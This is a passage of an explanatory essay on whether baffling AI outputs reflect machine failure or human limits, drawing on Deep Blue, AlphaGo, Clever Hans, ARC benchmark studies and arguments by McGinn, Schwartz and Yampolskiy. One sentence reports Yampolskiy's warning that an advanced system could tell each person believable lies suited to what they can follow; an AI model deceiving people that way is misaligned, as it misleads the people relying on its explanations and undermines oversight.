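# When an AI's response cannot be understood: machine failure, human limits, or no answer

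## The question and three puzzling moves in chess and Go

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce an *unexplained response*, which is an output, such as a move, an answer or a text, for which observers can find no reason, whether or not one exists. Some people take these responses for malfunctions, some suspect that the system has found something humans missed, and a few doubt that "intelligent" and "stupid" still mean anything in such cases.

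The puzzle is older than today's language models, and its best-documented cases come from board games. A game has fixed rules, a known aim and a definite result, and experts can re-examine the moves years later using the engineers' records and stronger programs. Three episodes, one from chess and two from Go, show how little we can conclude from the fact that a move baffles experts.

### Deep Blue's rook move, 1997

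In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue was already in a bad position when it moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move. Kasparov replied by pushing a pawn, and Deep Blue's team resigned. A rook check on f5 would have prolonged the game.

A bug had made Deep Blue play the move at random. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer, had already described the bug in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). In the relevant pages, which forum users later quoted to the computer scientist Robert Hyatt in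 *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hsu names rook to f5 as the intended move. He adds that the same bug, which had to do with how the program handled its clock, had earlier made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game. A member of the team fixed the bug on the night after game 1.

Kasparov's interpretation of the move is much less certain. The statistician Nate Silver, who had Campbell's account of the bug, argued in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the move badly shook Kasparov. Andrew Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* quotes Silver as writing that Kasparov concluded "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". *Behind Deep Blue*, a 2002 review of Hsu's book by ianb104, describes the reasoning behind such a conclusion. Kasparov's team spent the night on the move and decided that Deep Blue had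 avoided the natural continuation because it had found a checkmate many moves ahead on that line. On that reading, the alternative to the rook move also lost, but later.

This inference is understandable. Hyatt, who knew chess programs well, at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. Another participant said Hyatt had also analysed the rook move and thought it was possibly the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have implied an enormously deep search. Hyatt withdrew his objection to the bug explanation after looking at Hsu's pages.

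Kasparov denies that the move affected his later play. His longtime aide Mig Greengard passed the denial on to Foo, saying the idea was ridiculous. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), as summarised in Jason Collins's *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov recalls writing the move off as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do in lost positions. None of these witnesses is neutral, since Campbell and Hsu built the winning machine and Kasparov has a defeat to explain. Campbell had also only heard about the all-night analysis. The bug is about as well established as such a thing can be, and it seems likely that someone in Kasparov's camp read depth into the move. The claim that this cost him the match is conjecture. Campbell leans towards it but says he doesn't know whether it is true.

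Both sides agree that game 2 hurt Kasparov, but retellings confuse the moves involved. TIME attaches the glitch to the move in game 2 that made him suspect cheating, but that move was a good one, played on a different day from the glitch. At moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue could have gone after pawns with its queen. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, then placed a bishop where it stopped Kasparov's counterplay. Frederic Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints 1997 notes by the English grandmaster John Nunn, who called the decision at move 36 remarkable because most programs would have gone for the material immediately. The Conversation says Nunn called Deep Blue's reply to the pawn bait "stunning" and "exceptional", but in the notes reproduced by the chess writer Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, he used those words for a pawn advance ten moves earlier.

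The moves that made Kasparov suspect human help had an ordinary explanation. IBM released Deep Blue's logs in 2000, and Hyatt reproduces the entry for move 37. Deep Blue ranked the queen raid first until its search reached a depth of eleven plies (a ply is one move by one player). At that depth, the raid's score fell from 55 to 32 hundredths of a pawn, and the machine switched to the bishop move, which scored 37.

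Eight moves later, Deep Blue blundered. Kasparov could have forced a draw, but he resigned instead. According to Greengard, Kasparov didn't look for a draw because he assumed the computer would never have allowed one.

### AlphaGo's strange moves, 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, and won four. AlphaGo relied on two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of numbers during training. Its policy network identified promising moves, and its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

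WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported during the match that many experts had believed Go too complex for any program to have mastered yet. So when AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 went against what professionals are taught, commentators first took it for a mistake. The move proved strong, AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now cite move 37 as the standard example of a good move that a human would hardly have considered. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* noted that some commentators kept wondering whether other odd moves in the match were errors, but that most were only unusual.

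By game 4, observers had some reason to give a strange AlphaGo move the benefit of the doubt. Lee was losing that game when he played move 78, which the professional commentator Michael Redmond called "really brilliant", according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). AlphaGo answered badly and lost. Its baffling moves that day were mistakes, but according to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, commentators had again asked during the game whether they were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work in the end.

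Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in posts collected in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI AlphaGo program loses a game to Go champion* that AlphaGo made its error at move 79. The value network's estimate was then around 70% in AlphaGo's favour, and it fell sharply only at move 87. Hassabis had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, and he explained that he meant only this output. The estimate was wrong for eight moves, and a commentator who could have seen it would have been reassured.

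AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed Lee's game with a later program, KataGo, which keeps a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78. If KataGo is right, the move beat AlphaGo but would not have beaten a stronger opponent, and people admired it partly because Lee won. The people who build a program can't always judge its moves either. In his notes on game 5 in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early AlphaGo move looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. He didn't say which it was, although AlphaGo had won.

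The rook move to d1, move 37 and the play after move 78 puzzled expert observers in much the same way, because each time a strong system had done something they could not explain. A bug had picked the rook move, move 37 was good, and after move 78 the system was working as its builders intended but had misjudged the position. Observers could not have distinguished these cases by their puzzlement alone.

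### Four things "cannot understand" may mean

Someone who cannot understand a machine's response may have any of four complaints, and curing one often leaves the others where they were.

The observer may have been unable to *predict* the response, which is common and fairly harmless. A club player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can often follow them once someone explains them.

The observer may be unable to *see the reason* for the move. A reason, unlike a cause, is something that counts in favour of the move. The rook move had a cause, which the engineers found, but no reason. The quiet bishop move in game 2 had both, but outsiders had to wait three years to see the log.

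Sometimes the observer cannot read the response at all, as most people cannot read Hungarian. Game moves never raise this difficulty, because everyone can see what was played. Deep Blue's logs are harder to read, since a string like "qf2b6" is gibberish until someone explains that the white queen is going from f2 to b6. Some language models write garbled working notes before they answer, and it is not obvious that there is any key for decoding them.

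The observer may also be unable to say what the response is for. This problem is usually easy to miss in games, because everyone knows that a chess program plays to win. It is often easy to miss in mathematics too. People who cannot follow the proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI claimed in 2026 can still say what it is supposed to establish. But even in chess, the purpose of a move can be unclear. Boyd lists purposes that Kasparov might have imagined for the rook move, such as throwing a lost game to confuse him or luring him into overconfidence. Once an observer allows for aims like these, almost any blunder can seem deliberate.

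### Opaque systems, competence and performance

An *opaque system* is one whose outputs people can observe without understanding how it produces them. Opacity depends on the observer. Deep Blue was opaque to Kasparov at the board, but much less so to the engineers, who had written its instructions, kept its logs and repaired the bug overnight. In an interview for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell contrasted Deep Blue's older kind of AI with systems built on neural networks, which he called "very black box". He said these systems have millions of parameters and are not good at explaining their recommendations. AlphaGo uses neural networks. DeepMind could read off a 70% chance of winning, but that figure doesn't include the reasons for it.

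*Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. The distinction comes from linguistics, where it separates a speaker's knowledge of a language from slips of the tongue. Deep Blue's rook move was a slip of performance. By Hsu's account, the program had already settled on the better move and then failed to play it, so the blunder is almost no evidence of how well it could play chess. Its blunder at the end of game 2 looks more like a limit of competence. Albert Silver thinks it quite possible that the machine could not search deeply enough to see the draw. AlphaGo's trouble in game 4 was also a problem of competence, because its value network misjudged the position for several moves in a row.

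A machine's mistake and a limit in human understanding can look identical to an observer, who sees only the machine's performance. A very competent system can also have gaps that people easily overlook. Greengard writes that Kasparov was bewildered after game 2 by how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game". A human grandmaster's strengths and weaknesses tend to be related, so one superb move is decent evidence about the next. Deep Blue's were not related in that way, and Kasparov resigned a game he could have drawn.

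### Three answers, and a fourth possibility

One answer to an unexplained response is that the machine failed. Nobody can find a reason because there is none, and anyone who claims otherwise needs evidence. The rook on d1 is the model case. A second answer is that human understanding fell short. A reason exists, but observers lack the knowledge, the time or perhaps the kind of mind needed to find it. Move 37 is the usual example. A third answer is that the word "intelligent" has lost its use. People learned the word from conduct whose point they could see, so when nobody can see a point, calling the conduct brilliant or stupid adds nothing to saying that it happened. This answer is weaker in chess and Go, where the score provides a standard for judging moves, than in activities where nobody keeps score.

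A strange response may be alien without being better than a human one, though the first two answers tend to assume that it must fall either below the human standard or above it. Campbell says chess taught him that there is more than one way to look at a complex problem. Humans rely on pattern recognition and intuition, while machines search through millions or billions of possibilities, and he regards the two approaches as complementary.

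Deep Blue's tenth move in game 1 was a small pawn push on the edge of the board. Nunn, a grandmaster, called it "worse than useless". Albert Silver checked it in 2014 with Komodo 8, a program far stronger than Deep Blue. Komodo ranked the move Nunn had recommended higher, but it rated Deep Blue's choice as perfectly playable and the position as even. The move was therefore neither a blunder nor a discovery. Moves like this may well be more common than the famous ones, but they decide few games and hardly anyone goes back to examine them.

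## The case for treating an unexplained answer as a failure

The simplest argument for presuming failure is that bad answers far outnumber good ones. A Go board has 361 points, and in most positions only a handful of the legal moves are any good. The share is even smaller for written answers, since almost every possible string of words is useless as an answer to a given question. A malfunction, such as the bug that made Deep Blue pick its rook move at random, will therefore probably produce a bad answer, and probably one that makes no sense. For an output to be right in a way nobody can follow, it has to be one of the few good answers and also one that experts would not recognise as good.

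Counting alone doesn't settle much, because a strong program doesn't choose at random. How often its right answers baffle people, compared with its wrong ones, matters more. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and 1% of its right answers and half of its wrong answers baffle experts. Out of 10,000 answers, 95 would be right and baffling, and 250 would be wrong and baffling. An expert who presumed failure whenever an answer was baffling would be correct about 72% of the time. If the system were right 99% of the time, the expert would be correct only about a third of the time. These percentages are made up, but they show why the presumption can be sensible even for a good system, and why it weakens as the system improves.

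People are also poor at noticing when an answer has no reason behind it. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, imitated a psychotherapist by filling in sentence templates. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) recalls in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that some people nonetheless felt it understood and sympathised with them. If templates can give that impression, the feeling that a strange answer must be deep is very weak evidence that it is.

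### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

In the 1890s the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain what it did. A dog that lifts the latch of a gate might understand latches, or it might have stumbled on the trick and repeated it. Without further evidence, Morgan would have us assume the second. Someone applying the canon to an unexplained response from a machine would favour a bug, a memorised phrase or a statistical quirk as the explanation over an insight that humans missed. Morgan later added that the higher explanation is allowed when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

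The standard cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a German horse whom admirers hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his trainer was absent. An official study that year concluded his abilities were genuine.

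In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under varied conditions. The horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Ordinary performances could not show whether Hans was doing sums or reading faces, because the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Pfungst concluded that Hans watched for slight, unintentional changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping. Even Pfungst, who knew about these changes, could not suppress his own well enough to fool the horse.

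Hans's answers were correct, so the case is a warning about successes too. The lower explanation can also be interesting in its own right, since Hans did have an unusual skill, though not the one people credited him with.

AI systems have produced close parallels. Mitchell describes a program that classified images of skin tumours successfully, but partly by detecting rulers, which images of harmless tumours tended not to include. Another program reached human-level scores on a reasoning test partly by favouring answers containing the word "not", which were more likely to be correct.

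### Mitchell's six principles

In a 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that AI researchers should borrow experimental methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. She proposed six principles, which she discussed again in a 2026 article for AI Magazine.

Her first principle is that researchers should be aware of their tendency to see human traits in other things. Mitchell's account of the lecture includes photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, but the monkey's expression is a sign of terror and the robot's is a programmed response to a human face.

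Mitchell's second principle, which she considers perhaps the most important, is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Her examples are Clever Hans and a long dispute about infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. They nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful individuals. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies' preference seemed to follow it. The original team challenged that result in 2015, and a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

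Her third principle is to vary the test items in ways that should not matter. She and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When they rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (Yale Review, 2026) gives an example from tests by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't change the total of 190, but every model the researchers tested scored substantially lower on problems with irrelevant details like this one.

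The remaining principles are to be curious about the mechanism behind a score, to separate performance from competence, and to analyse failures and take negative results seriously. Failures can be very informative. GPT-4, for example, made more errors when the correct output was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more likely output. This pattern would baffle anyone who knew nothing about how the model learned to predict text.

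Most of the principles make it harder to credit a machine with an ability, but the one about performance and competence can make it easier. The psychologist Jean Piaget noted that babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and argued that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later researchers think these babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Someone who followed all six principles would therefore not simply assume that machines are stupid.

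### The reasons behind correct answers

Mitchell's group applied her principles to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set, with 480 test items built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which is due to appear at NeurIPS 2026.

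The researchers asked each model for the finished grid and for its rule in words. They then judged by hand whether the rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, a different rule that still fitted the examples, or a rule that did not fit them. On grids alone, o3 did about as well as people. It got 75.6% right when it read the puzzles as text and could run Python code, against 73% for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) had reported only 25% for GPT-4 on ConceptARC. The table shows the percentage of correct grids in the 2025 study that came with each kind of rule.

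| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Humans | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Mitchell summarises this as about 70% for the models and about 90% for humans. The human figure (91.1%) leaves out rules that the team could not classify because they were missing or unclear. Counting all of those as failures would lower it to 74.0%, about the same as the models' score. That seems too harsh, since someone who describes a rule badly may still have understood it. The team judged the rule to be unintended or wrong for about 7% of the humans' correct grids and about 27% of o3's. There is probably a real gap, but the comparison between 70% and 90% is less reliable than it sounds.

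The models' unintended rules were often very odd. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number from 0 to 9, and some rules depended on these numbers. In one puzzle about above and below, the solver was meant to notice that one colour was in the wrong place. o3's rule instead picked the colour with the highest number, which happened to be the misplaced one in both examples. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Another o3 rule ignored the horizontal and vertical directions that its puzzle was about, but only two answers were plausible, so such a rule would be right about half the time.

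These cases support presuming failure because they show what unusual reasons can look like once someone uncovers them. Mitchell reports that the unintended and wrong rules mostly used less abstract features than the concepts the designers had in mind. These rules don't look like insights beyond human ability.

A stated rule might not be how the model reached its grid. Beger and colleagues found that when the models were given the puzzles as text, the rule described the grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, though a rule can describe a grid without having produced it. The models were also inconsistent. When the team ran a subset of puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The examples are therefore better evidence of a general pattern than of a fixed strategy for any one puzzle.

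The group also ran an experiment rather like Pfungst's. They replaced the ten numbers in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. The researchers call the study preliminary and suspect that the model had become too used to the numbers in training.

Newer models show a similar weakness. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on ARC's public training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for its rule, judge which examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to an input. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%.

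Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The paper has no formal human comparison, so it is unclear how much ordinary people's scores would drop. The more telling result is that the models often contradicted their own rule even after writing it correctly as a program. Someone who understood the rule would be unlikely to do that often.

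### When the fault lies in the test

The main reply is that a failure may reflect a flaw in the test rather than a lack of ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued this in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), and the ConceptARC results are good evidence for it. When Beger and colleagues showed the models pictures instead of numbers, o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items. Gemini produced 5.8% of the grids correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place, so their grid scores understated their ability at abstraction.

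Formatting errors also lowered Claude's score on the text puzzles. Without Python, it scored 60.2%, but 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format. In many of the answers that looked like failed reasoning, Claude had produced the correct grid but hadn't followed the instructions about brackets and commas.

*Anthropocentric bias* is the error of judging a system incapable because it fails, or succeeds, in a way unlike a human's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish two forms. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability, when the failure may have another cause. In one of their examples, researchers found that people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Another researcher,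 Andrew Lampinen, pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf raise the same worry about Mitchell and Lewis's rearranged alphabets. Taylor Webb and his colleagues, whose earlier study had found that GPT-3 was good at analogies, replied that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to count letters. Language models count badly unless they can run code. If that is why they failed, the puzzles don't show much about their ability to reason by analogy. Mitchell and Lewis can answer that people also have to keep track of positions in the new alphabet, and they succeed. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but say the task may be much harder for a model than for a person who can look back at the alphabet. The obvious way to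 settle the dispute is to test the analogies again without the need to count.

Millière and Rathkopf's second form, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that when a model does as well as people but uses a different strategy, its solution cannot be general. Their example is addition. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on sums outside the table, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no human adds that way.

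I don't think mechanistic chauvinism is quite the right charge against the ConceptARC study, even though it scored the models against the rules that human designers had in mind. Beger and colleagues say explicitly that they don't regard the unintended rules as incorrect. They are concerned that many of these rules wouldn't carry over to similar puzzles. For example, a rule that relies on colour numbers fails when someone renumbers the colours. Claude's rule for overlapping shapes would have worked on that puzzle's other test grids, but not on close variants where the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle. Millière and Rathkopf also treat generality as the mark of competence, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

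The evidence is mixed on how general the models' rules are. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on models with published weights. Even the best model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, which suggests a patchy grasp of the rules. Inside the models, however, puzzles were grouped by the operation they required, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules were quite different. The models seem to have formed some general categories, though mostly not the ones the benchmark's designers had chosen.

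In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up human tests for AI altogether. That would remove some unfair comparisons in both directions, but researchers would still need to find out why a model gave a particular answer.

### A presumption that evidence can overturn

Morgan's canon is hard to apply to machines because it relies on a scale of higher and lower faculties. People have a rough idea of how such a scale might run from a worm to a chimpanzee, but it is much less clear whether a chess program's search through millions of positions is higher or lower than a grandmaster's intuition. A general method for addition might be simpler than a table of memorised sums, although it seems to deserve more credit. The canon is more useful here as a rule that anyone who claims an unexplained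 response has a hidden reason bears the burden of proof, and should have some evidence besides the response itself.

That burden seems fair for a single answer from a system with no strong record. Nobody should act on a baffling medical recommendation just because the machine might have had a good reason for it. Kasparov gave Deep Blue too much credit and resigned a game he could have drawn.

The case is much weaker for concluding that a system lacks an ability than for concluding that its answer was probably a mistake. The model may have misread a picture, used the wrong format or had too little time to compute. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that successes and failures both "offer only defeasible evidence", which further findings can overturn. Morgan made a similar qualification, allowing the higher explanation once there was independent evidence for it.

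I would keep the presumption of failure but be fairly willing to give it up. The commentators who first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake made a reasonable guess about a program with a short public record. They would have been unreasonable only if they had still called it a mistake after seeing how well it worked.

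## The case that the limits are ours

People who think the limits are ours expect many more cases like move 37, because nothing guarantees that humans can find every good reason.

The claim has a mild and a strong version. In the mild version, people miss some reasons because they lack knowledge or time, but they could learn to understand them. Hardly anyone would deny that. In the strong version, some reasons are beyond any human mind, however long it works at them. Move 37 supports only the mild version, since Go players now consider it a good move.

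### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a well-known defence of the strong version in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, which introduced the idea of *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can presumably grasp things that rats cannot, and people know what an electron is while monkeys never will. McGinn thinks it would be surprising if the human mind were the first with no such gaps. He cites Thomas Nagel, who had argued, against Donald Davidson and others, that there could be properties people can never grasp.

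A property is no less real because some mind can't grasp it. Ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it. McGinn also describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind might see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never work out the explanation, because it can't perceive atoms. It might decide that freezing was magic. Someone who calls a machine's response senseless could be making a similar mistake.

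McGinn separates the possibility of closure from the claim that it holds in a particular case. He argues that it holds for consciousness, which he thinks people will never explain. He admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and he adds other arguments, such as that introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. John Locke's similar belief that the true science of matter would always be beyond us is an awkward precedent, and McGinn concedes that it now looks wrong.

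Critics dispute that bafflement implies closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to represent a true theory from being unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, but few claim to be able to picture what it describes. The philosopher Diana Pérez points out that one of McGinn's main reasons for closure is the modular view that the mind consists of specialised parts. If human thought is more flexible than that, this reason is much weaker.

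The argument is even weaker for a machine's response. McGinn can be confident that consciousness has an explanation, because brains somehow produce it. A machine's response must have a cause too, but the cause may be a bug, as it was for Deep Blue's rook move. Closure could explain why nobody sees the reason for a response, if there is one, but it gives no grounds for thinking there is.

### Schwartz on machines that need not explain themselves

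The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argues that the wish to understand AI in human terms is an anthropocentric bias. His best example, from his own field, is identifying top quarks, unstable particles that physicists can detect only through what they decay into. The traditional method is to look for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated data, with no theory built in, does significantly better.

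Physicists have tried to find out why by extracting a few quantities they understand from the network. According to Schwartz, the network always does better than those quantities alone, and its value lies in the part they leave out, which he expects to grow. He also suspects that machines may come to use concepts more powerful than symmetry, which physicists prize partly because it makes the laws of physics easier for people to think about.

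The top-quark result fits the strong version of the claim, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. The network might be adding up a very large number of small clues, each of which a physicist could understand, but which together are too many for anyone to hold in mind. Schwartz says that the machine understands data in a "qualitatively different way", but its advantage over a handful of simple quantities would look much the same under either explanation.

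Schwartz's broader argument rests on how fast models were growing. The human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, had 540 billion parameters. He estimated that such models were growing about tenfold a year, which would have closed the gap in a little over two years. He called this a crude estimate. Even if it were exact, a model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses could still reason in ways people can follow.

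Schwartz also replies to the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a human. He says that a Nobel laureate and a child have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales, so we can learn little about machines from the fact that one can teach the other. Where the gap in capacity is larger, as between a human and a cat, nobody expects one to teach the other calculus.

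This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks that a machine can't understand what it can't explain to us. It's less convincing as a prediction, because people, unlike cats, can ask what a derivative is, take notes, and split a problem among a thousand others. Some evidence also suggests that machines and people arrive at overlapping concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without seeing any human games, yet the 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. That overlap gives a teacher somewhere to start, though it leaves open how much of the network has no human counterpart.

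### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to show that humans cannot fully understand some of the decisions of advanced AI systems. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it could be both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

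His simplest argument concerns a system that approves mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentioned only the top one or two facts would be clear, but it would leave out the rest, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of N binary digits, but only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without loss. He concludes that for some decisions, no explanation that keeps everything relevant is shorter than the full model.

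The counting argument is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, nearly all of which look random. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten digits. A trained network's decisions are a very unusual sample of those strings. A network can learn to do well on new cases only if its data contain regularities, and regularities make compression possible. Yampolskiy objects that a system that makes only decisions it can explain would not make the best ones. That is true only if the best decision is sometimes unexplainable, which is what he needs to show.

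Yampolskiy also changes what he means by an explanation. In his argument about compression, it's a full account of how the system reached its decision, but in his argument about incomprehensibility, the ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. His example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that proof, and it gives a perfectly accurate reason for the move, but it leaves out almost everything about the program's computations. So there may be short reasons for a system's decisions even if the system is far too large to describe. He is right, though, that some proofs are too long or complicated for anyone to follow.

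He also argues from intelligence tests that, because nobody has ever scored above 250, no human could understand a concept that required an IQ of 250. But IQ scores rank people against other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and no one can work out which ideas would require it. Explaining a hard idea to someone less able is difficult, but this argument doesn't show where explanation becomes impossible.

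The argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. In any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements about numbers have no proof. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto such statements and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But he says he doesn't claim the mapping preserves what the decisions are about. Without that, an unprovable statement about numbers has no bearing on why a bank turned someone down. The theorem also limits machines that reason within a formal system as much as it limits people, so it can't show that the fault is ours.

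These arguments depend mostly on the requirement that an explanation be 100% accurate. People don't meet that requirement either, as Yampolskiy notes when he says that most can't explain how they recognise a face. A partial explanation can still be true and useful. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that the same application with a higher income would have succeeded, and could check this by running the system again.

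Yampolskiy himself seems to accept that the barrier is practical. He compares people to simple automata, which can't recognise some languages that more powerful machines can, but grants that people with infinite time would belong to the same class as those machines. Nobody has infinite time, so the practical limits still matter. Short explanations leave things out, and he warns that an advanced system could exploit this by telling each person believable lies suited to what they can follow.

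### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Experiments on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, give more direct evidence that machines can use information people miss. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier label it wrongly. When such a change leads a classifier to label a picture of a dog as a cat, the program looks simply stupid.

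Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether these changes contained real information. They gave each picture in a training set a new label chosen at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, and stored it under that label. To a human, the results looked like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. The team trained new classifiers only on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels.

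In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat and every cat as a ship. This was a harder test, because a classifier that learned from the visible content of these pictures would label normal pictures of dogs as cats. The table shows the percentage of normal test pictures that the classifiers labelled correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so guessing would score about 10%.

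| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

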